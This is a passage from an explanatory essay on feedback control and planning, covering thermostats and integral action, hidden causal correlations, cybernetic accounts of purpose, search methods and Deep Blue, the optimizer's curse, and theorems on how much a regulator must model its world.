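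The effect of a stuck thermometer depends on the control rule. If the set point is 20 °C and the reading is stuck at 19.4 °C, the proportional controller sees a permanent error of about 0.6 degrees and runs the heater at only about 6 percent of full power. On a freezing day the room would cool to roughly 2 °C. With integral action, the running total of the error would keep rising until the heater reached full power, within about four days, and the room would head toward 40 °C. Integral action removes the difference between the thermometer's reading and the set point, so it brings the room to 20 °C only if the thermometer works.

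A designer could add an alarm that goes off when an hour of heating leaves the reading unchanged. The alarm would catch the fault without a planner, but the designer would have to think of the fault beforehand.

### How good control hides its causes

Someone studying the records of a well-heated house can easily conclude that the heating does nothing. *The Road to Wanting* describes a hypothetical scientist who finds that cold weather has no visible effect on the indoor temperature, only on gas consumption. Another finds that gas consumption varies a lot over a winter's day while the house stays equally warm, and concludes that burning gas doesn't affect the temperature. In summer, gas consumption drops and the house is warmer, which makes it look as if burning gas cools houses.

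The room equation shows how this happens. With integral action, the heater runs at 0.5 when it is 0 °C outside and at 0.25 when it is 10 °C outside, and the room ends up at 20 °C both times because the extra heat offsets the extra cold. Proportional control makes the data even more misleading, because the room is at 16 °C with a setting of 0.4 and at 18 °C with a setting of 0.2. Across such days, more heating is perfectly correlated with lower indoor temperatures.

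Kennaway simulated an integral controller that opposed a randomly varying disturbance, and measured the correlations between the variables. A correlation of 1 or −1 means that two quantities vary in exact proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The controller's output and the disturbance both directly affected the controlled quantity, but their correlations with it were 0.002 and 0.043, too small to distinguish from chance. The output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although the disturbance could influence the output only through the controlled quantity.

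The controlled quantity was exactly the sum of the output and the disturbance, so adding the measured disturbance to the output can recover the missing connection, but only if the measurements include nearly all of the disturbance. When Kennaway left out a part that made up a tenth of the disturbance's variance, the correlation between the measured sum and the controlled quantity fell from 1 to 0.13. The controller had kept that quantity so steady that it varied much less than the part he left out.

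Methods for inferring causes from correlations often assume *faithfulness*, roughly that if one variable affects another, the two are correlated. Defenders of the assumption usually argue that two effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence. Kennaway replies that a controller's function is to cancel effects, so the correlations don't appear even with more data or slightly different controller settings. His evidence is theoretical, and he leaves open how much the problem distorts real data from genetics or brain imaging.

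An experimenter who can change the set point can learn more than someone who only has records. When Kennaway varied the set point as well, the correlation between the output and the controlled quantity rose to 0.72. Likewise, if we turn up the thermostat, gas consumption and temperature rise together.

### From feedback as purpose to the control of perception

The 1943 paper on the light-seeking machine is best known for proposing that feedback explains purpose. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which was meant to forecast where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The paper became central to the founding of cybernetics, which studied machines and living things as systems of control.

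Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behavior by what an object does, without considering what is inside it. Behavior is *purposeful* if we can interpret it as directed toward a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object has a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully, but a clock does not, because its orderly running has no such final condition. They call purposeful behavior *teleological* if the remaining error relative to the goal guides it. The word traditionally suggested that a future goal causes present behavior. They avoid that suggestion by treating purpose as independent of causality and claiming only that the error controls the behavior.

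American psychologists and philosophers were already discussing thermostats and engine governors in this way in 1916 and 1917, according to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a dissertation on purpose in biology. One of them, Ralph Barton Perry, doubted that constant adjustment was enough to make something purposeful. He thought we can speak of means and ends only where an animal tries out actions and learns which ones succeed.

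The main criticism of the 1943 account concerns goals that don't exist yet or never will. Perry had already noted that someone can hunt for a pin where there is none. Nahas reports that the philosopher Richard Taylor later criticized cybernetics for locating goals in the environment. A torpedo may pick up signals from a ship, but the person hunting for a pin receives none from the missing pin. Likewise, when a thermostat is set to 20 °C in a room at 16 °C, nothing at 20 °C sends it a signal. Its sensor responds to the actual temperature, and the goal is a setting inside the device.

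Taylor (1950) also attacked the definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observing that under them a perfectly still object would show "behavior" if the things around it moved. In their reply the same year, Rosenblueth and Wiener still insisted that purpose should be recognizable from the act, without any study of the object's structure. According to Nahas, they also extended the term to passive objects such as a compass needle. That concession weakened their position, because a compass needle turns north much as a ball rolls into a valley, with no measured error to guide it.

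Nahas favors a further objection, which the philosopher Hans Jonas expressed as a difference between serving a purpose and carrying one out. The thermostat serves its owner, who wants to be warm, and has no purpose of its own. This seems right about where the set point comes from, but the explanation of how the room stays warm is the same no matter who chose the set point or why.

In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), the control engineer William Powers proposed that living things act to keep their perceptions at internal reference values, using many feedback controllers arranged in a hierarchy. Higher controllers act by changing the reference values of lower ones. For example, when someone takes a drink, a controller for getting the glass to the mouth could set the arm's desired position. Lower controllers could then adjust the muscles to match that position, however heavy the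 glass is, so the person doesn't have to choose a force for each muscle.

This changes what counts as the cause of a behavior. Psychologists at the time usually described behavior as a response caused by a stimulus. The Psychologist, a British magazine, explains the difference with a sugary meal. In Powers's view, the sugar is a disturbance to the blood sugar level, which the body controls, rather than a stimulus that triggers a response.

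Powers writes about perception because a controller can hold only its own reading steady. In Kennaway's example, a candle near a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder. If the candle warms the sensor by 3 °C, a thermostat with integral action keeps the sensor at 20 °C while the rest of the room settles at 17 °C. The thermostat can't distinguish the candle from a crowd of people or a warm day.

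The main difficulty for Powers's theory is that feedback doesn't seem to guide every action. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a snake striking at a frog, so fast that signals from the eye probably couldn't reach the muscles in time to correct the strike. One can answer that the snake controls something slower, such as whether it has eaten, and strikes again if it misses. But if we can always propose another hidden perception and reference value, the theory risks fitting any behavior.

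Powers had a test that reduces this risk. An experimenter guesses which quantity an animal or device controls, then applies a disturbance that should change it. If the quantity hardly changes, and something else varies to oppose the disturbance, the guess gains support. If the quantity changes as much as expected from physics, the guess is probably wrong. The disturbance must be small and slow enough for a controller to handle, so the test doesn't suit a snake's strike.

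### Does the room control the thermostat?

In a feedback loop, each side affects the other. The heater changes the room's temperature, which in turn changes the heater setting. One could therefore say that the room controls the thermostat, switching it on whenever the temperature falls below 20 degrees. The rule u = K(20 − T) even gives the heater setting u as a function of the room's temperature T.

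The two descriptions make different predictions about what stays constant. With integral action, the heater setting falls from 0.5 to 0.25 when the outside warms from 0 to 10 °C, while the room returns to 20 °C. If the room were holding the thermostat at some target, we would expect the heater setting to stay steady and the temperature to vary. Changing the parts also suggests that the thermostat is controlling the room. Turning the dial to 22 °C changes the room's temperature, whereas insulating the room to halve its heat loss leaves the temperature at 20 °C and halves the heater setting.

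So the thermostat controls the room in a way that the room doesn't control the thermostat, even though each affects the other. Strictly, it controls the temperature at its sensor, as the candle shows. It can also lose that control. At full power the heater keeps the room 40 °C warmer than the outside, so it can't hold the room at 20 °C when the outside temperature is below −20 °C. At −30 °C the heater setting stays at 1, the room settles at 10 °C, and the indoor temperature rises and falls with the weather.

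## How a planner works

A thermostat whose heater is already at full power has nothing else to try, whereas a planner can compare several courses of action.

### Five parts and a small map

Suppose a traveler at S wants to reach a goal, G, two kilometers away on the other side of a river. Road A runs one kilometer toward the goal and ends at the riverbank. Road B runs two kilometers away from the goal to a bridge, and from there it is another three kilometers to G.

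| Place | Straight-line distance to G | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| S | 2 km | to A (1 km), to B (2 km) |
| A (riverbank) | 1 km | back to S (1 km) |
| B (bridge) | 2.8 km | back to S (2 km), on to G (3 km) |

A rule that always reduces the distance to the goal sends the traveler to A. The only road from there leads back to S, which is farther from G, so the traveler stops at the river, as the drop of water stopped in its hollow.

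A planner uses five parts to find the other route and follow it. Its *world model* is the list of roads and their lengths. A *generator* produces options, which are sequences of roads such as S–A, S–B–G and S–A–S–B–G. For each option, the planner uses the model to predict where the traveler will end up and how far he will have walked. An *evaluator* rates the predictions. It rejects S–A because that route doesn't end at G, and it scores the other two at 5 and 7 kilometers. A *rule for choosing* picks the route with the lowest score, and *execution* is walking to the bridge and on to G.

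The rule for choosing doesn't have to select the best option. If it selected the first route under 8 kilometers, the traveler might walk to the riverbank and back before heading for the bridge.

A system can have a world model without being a planner. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski describes guided missiles that use a simple model to track their target but probably calculate their steering from a formula, though he isn't sure how real missiles do it. A missile that works this way isn't a planner because it makes predictions without comparing alternatives.

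### The cost of looking ahead

The small map has only a few sensible routes, but with 10 options at each of 6 steps, there are a million (10⁶) possible sequences. Each further step multiplies that number by ten. A computer that rates a million sequences per second needs one second for 6 steps, more than eleven days for 12, and about 32,000 years for 18.

A planner's answer may arrive too late to be useful. *Agent Design Space*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, describes *anytime algorithms*, which keep the best solution found so far and can return it whenever someone needs it. In the textbook's example, the solution improves with more computing while the penalty for waiting grows steadily. The agent does best if it acts after about 2.5 units of time. If it waits longer than 4.3 units, it does worse than if it had acted immediately on its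 first guess.

### Working backward from the goal

The mathematician Richard Bellman found a way to avoid listing whole sequences of decisions. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), he says the task is so large because it demands too much information. It is enough to know the best decision for each state the system might be in, without settling every later decision in advance.

His *principle of optimality* says that whatever the first decision is, the remaining decisions in an optimal plan must be the best ones for the state it leads to. If they weren't, we could replace them with better ones and improve the whole plan. Feynman's argument about short stretches of a path uses the same reasoning. For a process with N steps left, Bellman writes

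f_N(p) = max over k of f_(N−1)(T_k(p))

Here p is the current state, T_k(p) is the state that decision k leads to, and f_N(p) is the best final result attainable from p in N steps.

On the map, the traveler wants the shortest total distance, so the equation becomes

V(place) = min over roads of [length of the road + V(the place it leads to)]

V is the shortest distance from a place to the goal, so V(G) = 0. Working backward from G, we get V(B) = 3. The route from S through B is 2 + 3 = 5 kilometers. The route through A is 1 + V(A), but the only road from A leads back to S, so V(A) = 1 + V(S). Going through A is therefore 2 kilometers longer than the best route from S, so V(S) = 5 and V(A) = 6.

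This method, *dynamic programming*, saves work when many sequences pass through the same states. Suppose the 10 options at each of the 6 steps always lead to the same 10 towns. There are still a million sequences, but a planner working backward rates only 10 options in each of 10 towns for each step, or at most 600 in total.

When an action can have several results, the planner averages over them. The usual form of the *Bellman equation* is

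V(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′)]

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. R(s,a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

*Decision Processes*, another section of the textbook, applies this to a robot on a grid of 100 squares with four possible moves. A policy assigns one move to each square, so there are 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰. *Value iteration* starts with any guess for V and repeatedly recalculates it from the right-hand side of the equation, which avoids comparing the policies. Each pass rates four moves on each of the 100 squares, for 400 ratings. With γ = 0.9, each pass reduces the largest error in V by at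 least a tenth, so 44 passes, or 17,600 ratings, remove at least 99 percent of it.

However, the number of states can also become too large to handle. Just thirty true-or-false features give more than a billion states, and no computer could store a value for every chess position.

### Heuristics, pruning and Deep Blue

A *heuristic* is a quick estimate of how promising a state is. The search algorithm A* (pronounced "A star") adds the distance traveled so far to an estimate of the distance left, and always extends the route with the lowest sum. If the estimate is the straight-line distance, the route to A scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the route to B scores 2 + 2.8 = 4.8. The algorithm tries to extend the route to A first, but the only road from A leads back. It then extends the route to B and reaches G after a total distance of 5. No road is shorter than a straight line, so the algorithm can stop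 once every unfinished route has a sum of at least 5.

The distance-reducing rule got stuck at the river because it relied on straight-line distance. A* uses the same distance only to set the order in which it searches routes, so exploring the dead end takes a moment of computing instead of a walk.

*Pruning* means dropping options without examining them fully. Suppose a chess program has found a move that keeps the game even against any reply. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that captures the program's knight and gives up nothing in return. It can drop the second move without looking at the other replies, because the opponent could always choose that one. This is *alpha-beta pruning*, and it never changes the value of the best move found.

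A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average. A program that looks six moves ahead, three for each side, has 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, final positions to rate. With alpha-beta pruning, it needs to rate only about 86,000 if it always examines the best move first. Real programs save less because they have to guess which move is best.

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997. The machine had 480 custom chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions per second in searches longer than a minute. In three minutes it searched all lines of play to an average depth of 12.2 *plies* (a ply is one move by one player). At 126 million positions per second, rating all 35¹² final positions of a 12-ply search without pruning would take about 850 years.

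Deep Blue's world model consisted of the rules of chess and the assumption that the opponent would choose the reply that was worst for Deep Blue. Each chip had a circuit that generated legal moves, beginning with captures of valuable pieces by less valuable ones, since good moves are often among them. The evaluator scored the position at the end of each line using about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king and the arrangement of the pawns. Deep Blue then chose the move with the best result against the strongest replies, and a team member played it on the board.

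The software part of the search also stored results for positions it had already examined. Different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, so storing results avoided repeated work, much as dynamic programming does.

An earlier version of Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov 4 to 2 in 1996. Campbell and his colleagues concluded that its search was good enough and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluator. But they also more than doubled the number of chips, so we can't tell from the 3.5 to 2.5 victory how much the better evaluator contributed.

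### How far ahead to plan

The *planning horizon* is how far ahead a planner looks. *Agent Design Space* distinguishes planners with finite, indefinite and infinite horizons from agents that don't consider the future at all.

- With a *finite* horizon, the planner looks ahead a fixed number of steps. A doctor who has time for one test before treating a patient plans two steps.
- With an *indefinite* horizon, the planner looks ahead until it reaches some end, but doesn't know beforehand how many steps that will take. The traveler plans as far as G and ignores what he will do afterward.
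- With an *infinite* horizon, the process has no planned end. A walking robot has to keep its balance for as long as it runs.

A program that predicts where each road leads and then picks the one that ends closest to G is a planner with a horizon of one road. The textbook calls such planners *greedy* or *myopic*. Looking two roads ahead would be enough to find the way over the bridge.

*Decision Processes* includes an example in which the horizon changes the best action. Every weekend, Sam decides whether to party or relax.

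| State and action | Reward | Chance of being healthy next weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, relax | 7 | 95% |
| Healthy, party | 10 | 70% |
| Sick, relax | 0 | 50% |
| Sick, party | 2 | 10% |

If Sam plans only one weekend ahead, partying is better even when sick, because 2 is more than 0. Now suppose Sam plans two weekends ahead with γ = 0.8. The next weekend is worth 10 if Sam is healthy and 2 if Sam is sick, so the values for a sick Sam are

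relax: 0 + 0.8 · (0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 2) = 4.8

party: 2 + 0.8 · (0.1 · 10 + 0.9 · 2) = 4.24

Relaxing is now better. With an infinite horizon, the best policy is to party when healthy and relax when sick, which gives a total expected discounted reward of about 35.7 starting healthy and 23.8 starting sick. The discount keeps these totals finite. With rewards of at most 10 and γ = 0.8, no total can exceed 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50.

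A chess program usually has to stop searching long before the end of the game, which can cause a *horizon effect*. If the program is about to lose a piece, it may find a series of checks that delays the loss until after the last move it examines. The loss then disappears from its predictions, although nothing has prevented it. Deep Blue's designers dealt with this by searching further along lines where one side's moves forced the other's replies, which typically made the rest of the search two plies shallower.

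### Giving a planner a new target

The list of roads doesn't mark G as the goal, so if the traveler wants to fish at A instead, only the evaluator has to change. Once it accepts only routes that end at A, the same search over the same roads finds the 1-kilometer route. The evaluator could also require a walk that visits the bridge and ends back at S, which takes 4 kilometers. A thermostat's dial changes the target value of one measured quantity, whereas an evaluator can rate anything the model predicts. This makes planners easy to retarget in Flint's sense.

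In the Bellman equation, the probabilities P and the rewards R are separate inputs. Suppose Sam starts to enjoy parties a little less, so partying while healthy is worth 9 instead of 10. The best policy is now to relax every weekend, although the chances of getting sick haven't changed.

The model has to cover whatever the new goal depends on. A planner can't find the flattest route with a map that leaves out hills. Results computed for the old goal may also be useless. The table of distances to G doesn't show how to get to A, so the planner has to calculate a new one.

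A planner is often fast because it is fitted to one goal, which makes it harder to retarget. *Designing Agents*, also from the textbook, notes that tuning a model to particular goals makes decisions more efficient, but that designers often can't do this if the agent gets its goals only while running. Deep Blue's designers could adjust the weight of each feature of a chess position, but they couldn't add features to the finished chips.

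### When the plan fails

Suppose a flood has destroyed the bridge, but the map still shows it. The planner rates the route over the bridge at 5 kilometers and sends the traveler 2 kilometers in the wrong direction. A more thorough search wouldn't help. Demski points out that a search can only do as well as its model allows, while the agent's success depends on what happens in the world.

Small errors in a model can also accumulate. A robot can estimate its position from its own movements alone, a method called *dead reckoning*, but its wheels may slip or differ slightly in size from the ones in the model. If its heading is wrong by one degree, it will be about 17 meters off course after a kilometer. A model can still be useful if it is right at a coarser level. The traveler can get to the bridge with a map that doesn't show where the puddles are.

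A correct model can become outdated while the plan is under way. The police might close the bridge when the traveler is halfway there. In an example from *Agent Design Space*, a hotel might fill up before a travel-booking agent reserves a room. A planner can plan again only if it notices the change.

The planner may also never consider the best option. Suppose the river at A is shallow enough to wade across, and G is a kilometer from there in a straight line. The traveler could reach G in 2 kilometers, but a generator that only combines roads never proposes this route. The planner returns 5 kilometers as the best result, and nothing in its scores shows that it missed a shorter route.

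Sometimes a planner errs because its evaluator is flawed. The hardware of Deep Thought 2, a predecessor of Deep Blue, couldn't detect positions in which the players' remaining bishops stand on squares of opposite colors. Such endgames are much more likely to end in a draw, so a lead in them is worth less than it seems. The designers corrected for this in software, which slowed the machine and caused other errors in the search.

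### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest rating tends to select one that the evaluator has overrated, even if the evaluator makes no systematic errors. Suppose 100 options all have a true value of 0, and the evaluator rates each with a random error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest rating will be about 2.5 on average, although the option that received it is worth 0.

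| Number of equally good options | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement, in standard deviations | 0.85 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. It is closely related to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of options, but a planner that compares a million sequences can still be badly misled. (The figure for a million assumes independent errors, whereas plans that share steps also share some of their errors.)

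The curse is weaker when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the original article fixes a simulation mistake that had made the effect look too small, and gives new figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When neighboring values are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first published, and the best option gets the highest rating 73 percent of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the choice is right 98 percent of the time.

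A planner can overestimate an option and still be right to choose it. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses this in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), which discusses decision trees, where choices alternate with chance events. Taking the option that looks best at each point may be the right decision given the available information, but adding up the ratings of those options overstates the value of the whole tree. If a planner chooses among 10 equally good options at each of 6 steps, and every rating has a new independent error of one standard deviation, the overstatement would be about 1.5 standard deviations per step, or roughly 9 in total.

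A planner can choose badly when some ratings are less reliable than others. A commenter under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore gives 45 coins instead of 50.

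Smith and Winkler's correction is to combine each rating with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values that represents what we knew before rating the options. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the corrected value is

m + (estimate − m) · τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here m is the mean of the prior, τ is the standard deviation of the true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*, because it moves each estimate toward the mean. For the 100 equally good options, τ is 0, so every corrected value is 0. If the true values varied as much as the errors, a rating of 2.5 would shrink to 1.25. When all the ratings are equally reliable and share a prior, the correction changes the expected values but not the ranking.

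In the box example, the correction can change which box we choose. Suppose we know boxes usually contain about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of 5. The dice errors have a standard deviation of about 8, so we correct the label of 60 to an estimate of roughly 49, and the box with exactly 50 coins is the better choice. But if we had believed that boxes usually contain 48 coins, the corrected estimate would have been about 51, and we would still have chosen the wrong box.

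Several readers of the essay pointed out that it often isn't obvious which prior to use. One common answer is a *hierarchical* model, which estimates the mean and spread of the true values from the whole set of ratings. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version of shrinkage reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in tests at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong. But Meta has many similar cases to learn from, and a planner facing an unusual decision may have few.

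Another commenter suggested putting the most effort into checking the options that look best. If the planner rates its top choice again using new information, the new rating will be right on average, because its errors did not influence the selection. If the planner rates several top options again and picks the highest, the curse returns, although more accurate ratings make it smaller.

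## How much a system must know in order to steer

A planner needs a world model, but a thermostat holds a room at 20 °C without anything that looks like one. Several mathematical results set lower limits on how much a system must know in order to steer. Most concern *regulators*, meaning anything that acts to keep outcomes within a narrow range. The results differ in what they count as knowledge, and some prove less than people often claim.

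### Enough different responses

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, an early contributor to cybernetics, published the *law of requisite variety*. Its simplest form uses a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response the regulator can make, and each cell is the resulting outcome. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if a regulator always makes the same response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome.

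Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and a disturbance leaves it at any of them with equal probability. A regulator senses the position and can turn the dial forward by 0, 2, 4 or 6 places, passing from 7 back to 0. It can bring every even position to 0 and every odd position to 1, but it can't reduce the outcomes to one. Each of the four turns brings only one starting position to any given outcome, so at most four of the eight positions can end at the same place. In bits, the disturbance creates three bits of uncertainty and the regulator's response can remove at most two, leaving at least one.

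The law depends on the assumption about columns. If a spring pulls the dial back to 0 from every position, the regulator only has to let go. Similarly, a ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom without any response from a regulator.

A thermostat with only two responses, on and off, copes with many different outdoor temperatures, partly because it acts repeatedly. Ten decisions in a row allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different heating patterns. The room also loses heat by itself, so the effects of old disturbances fade.

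### What the good regulator theorem proves

Ashby's law concerns how many responses a regulator has, not how it chooses among them. *Law of Regulatory Models*, an entry in the online cybernetics reference Principia Cybernetica Web, presents the good regulator theorem as a stronger version of the law, in which a regulator must also be or have a representation of the system it regulates.

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), Conant and Ashby consider a system in state S, a regulator that takes an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. The regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, making the outcome as predictable as possible. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so that R = h(S) for some mapping h. Conant and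 Ashby call this regulator a model only in the sense that such a mapping exists.

To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator chooses randomly between two actions with different outcomes. Always choosing the outcome that is already more common overall would make Z more predictable, so the regulator isn't optimal. If both actions have the same outcome, the random choice doesn't affect Z, but a regulator that always took the same action would be simpler.

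*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives an example with three equally likely states, each of which allows an action that leads to outcome 1. One regulator takes the right action in two of the states and tosses a coin to choose its action in the third. It gets outcome 1 five times out of six, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If it took the right action in all three states, it would always get outcome 1 and the entropy would be zero.

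The good regulator theorem is much weaker than its title suggests, because h, the mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions, can give the same action in every state. A valve bolted shut keeps a tank empty whatever the water pressure is, so it would count as a model of the water supply. A regulator also counts as good if it keeps the entropy of outcomes low, even when those outcomes are undesirable. Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem, imagined a thermostat that reliably brings a room to 350 °F (177 °C), which would count as a good regulator.

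The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to the complete state of the system. A heater with an outdoor sensor comes closer to this than a thermostat does, and Conant and Ashby considered it the better kind of regulation. In their example, a cow stands in a stream of ice-cold air. Sensors in its skin detect the cold, and the cow produces extra heat before its blood cools. If it relied only on errors in its blood temperature, it couldn't react until that temperature had fallen. As with the heater's outdoor sensor, this advantage is limited to causes that the sensors detect.

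A commenter under *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objected that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modeling or learning anything, and that the theorem doesn't apply to it. The person who replied conceded that the theorem's setup is a toy model, useful for studying optimization rather than for building thermostats.

### When a stored summary has to be a model

John Wentworth, who wrote the essay on description length as johnswentworth, called Conant and Ashby's title and summary possibly the most misleading he had seen on a math paper. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he first drops the assumption of perfect information, so the regulator sees only some evidence X. If it maximizes expected utility and doesn't vary its behavior needlessly, its action depends only on P(S|X), the probabilities of the system's states given that evidence.

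Such a regulator acts as if it had calculated those probabilities, but a table that lists an action for every possible reading would produce the same behavior. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a similar result for regulators that minimize entropy, and stresses that this result also concerns behavior, not internal structure.

Wentworth then gives four conditions under which a regulator must store a model.

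- It makes the decisions with the highest expected utility.
- Information arrives in two rounds, and the regulator has to store something from the first round until it decides.
- It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions.
- The second round can set many different tasks. For any two different sets of probabilities that the first round might justify, at least one task calls for different decisions.

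Under these conditions, the regulator stores the equivalent of P(S|X). It keeps only the information that some task might require, and it must keep all of that information.

Suppose a scout looks at a bridge and a ford, each either open or closed, and leaves a note for a traveler. If the traveler will always use the bridge, one bit is enough. If the next day's load may require either crossing, the note needs two bits and describes the whole situation. If the scout can't see clearly, the note has to record probabilities. The note must distinguish a 60 percent chance that the bridge is open from a 70 percent chance only if, for some load, the trip is worth trying at 70 percent but not at 60.

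An on-off thermostat stores only whether the heater is running, and it always has the same task, so the theorem doesn't require it to store anything about the weather. The theorem also doesn't cover most real systems, because they decide fairly well but not optimally, or have storage to spare.

### Integral action as an internal model

Control theory has its own result about models, the *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Informally, if a controller brings the error to exactly zero for every disturbance in some class, and still does so when the properties of the controlled system change slightly, it must contain a part that can generate the same class of signals.

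Integral action is the simplest case. The thermostat's running total I changes at the rate k(20 − T), so once the error is zero, dI/dt = 0 and I can stay at any value. A constant outdoor temperature follows the same equation, dT_out/dt = 0. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes integral control as historically the clearest success of regulation theory. Integral control's internal model can generate any constant signal, which is often enough to handle constant disturbances.

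The same model fails when the weather changes steadily. Suppose the outdoor temperature falls by 0.1 °C per hour for several days. To hold the room steady, the heater setting must rise by 0.1/40 = 0.0025 per hour. With k = 0.01, I grows that fast only if the room stays 0.25 °C too cold. A second running total, which adds up the first, can generate a steadily rising signal and remove this error if the loop remains stable. To cancel a daily temperature cycle completely, the controller would need a part that oscillates with a period of exactly 24 hours. *Regulation without calibration* examines how far engineers can relax such requirements.

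A running total reproduces the pattern of a disturbance, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the heater stayed off. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues point out that "model" in their version of the theorem means a mapping between two systems. An outside designer can describe that mapping even if no mechanism in the controller corresponds to it. They add that one of the theorem's usual assumptions is quite strong and that many control strategies violate it.

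### Beliefs supplied by an observer

The same four researchers dropped those assumptions in a new theorem, published in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025). They consider pairs made up of a controller state and an environment state. A controller is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable pairs that the combined system never leaves once it is inside. An observer can treat the environment states paired with a given controller state in this set as the controller's "belief". The researchers prove that these beliefs always change consistently with the sensor readings, as they would for a person who rules out impossible states but may also forget some details.

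Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. A thermostat turns the heater on when it reads 19 °C and off when it reads 20 °C. The combined system then alternates between "on, 19 °C" and "off, 20 °C". An observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 °C while the heater is on and at 20 °C while it is off, and each new reading is consistent with that description.

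The theorem applies to every good regulator, even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. This explains why simple devices aren't counterexamples, but it also makes "having a model" much less informative, because it doesn't distinguish a doorstop from a planner. The observer also chooses what to treat as the agent and what its goal is.

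In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) measures regulation by how much it shortens the shortest program that can print a record of the outcomes. This measure doesn't use probabilities of states or an observer's list of beliefs. A week of temperatures in an unheated house takes a long list to record, while the record for a house kept at a steady temperature can be as short as "20 °C throughout". The more the regulator shortens the program, the more likely it is, by his result, that the regulator and its world have a lot of information in common. This doesn't prove that any particular regulator must contain a model.

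### What one observed bit is worth

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure knowledge as the information a controller gathers about a system's state, and success as the reduction in the system's entropy. They compare a controller that observes the system with one that acts blindly:

entropy removed with observation ≤ most entropy removable blindly + information gathered

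Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and the only actions are to leave it or turn it over. Acting without looking achieves nothing, because the coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone who looks gains one bit of information and can make sure the coin is heads, which removes one bit of entropy. Someone who gets only a glimpse and is right 90 percent of the time gains about 0.53 bits. The coin then ends up heads 90 percent of the time, and its entropy falls by the same 0.53 bits.

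He needs to look only because turning the coin over swaps heads and tails, so doing it blindly would leave him just as uncertain. If he could place the coin heads up whichever way it started, he could remove the whole bit of uncertainty without looking, as the spring did when it returned the dial to 0.

A controller needs more information when the system it steers is unstable. If small uncertainties about the system's position double at every step, the controller has to gather at least one bit per step to keep them from growing. In the heated room, by contrast, temperature differences shrink without any control.

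"Most entropy removable blindly" has to mean the most that the available actions could remove from any starting distribution, not just from the actual one. Suppose a tape holds 20 random bits, and a coin toss has decided which of two levers erases it, while the other does nothing. Pulling a lever blindly removes 10 bits of entropy. Observing which lever works takes one bit, and pulling that lever removes 20, which is 10 more. This is within the limit, because if the starting distribution had made it certain which lever works, pulling that lever would have removed 20 bits with no observation. So one observed bit can remove more than one extra bit in some situations.

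Wentworth asked a similar question about bits of optimization, which measure how improbable a good outcome is. According to *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, observing a single bit can allow arbitrarily many bits of optimization.

For example, imagine a printer with two sockets, only one of which works, as decided by a coin toss. A user wants it to print one particular 20-bit number and is indifferent among all other results. The baseline is sending a random number to a random socket. This has a one in 2²¹ chance of printing the right number, so printing it scores 21 bits. A user who sends the right number to a guessed socket succeeds half the time and averages 10.5 bits. A user who first checks which socket works always scores 21. Observing that one bit adds 10.5 bits of optimization, and it would add more if the number were longer.

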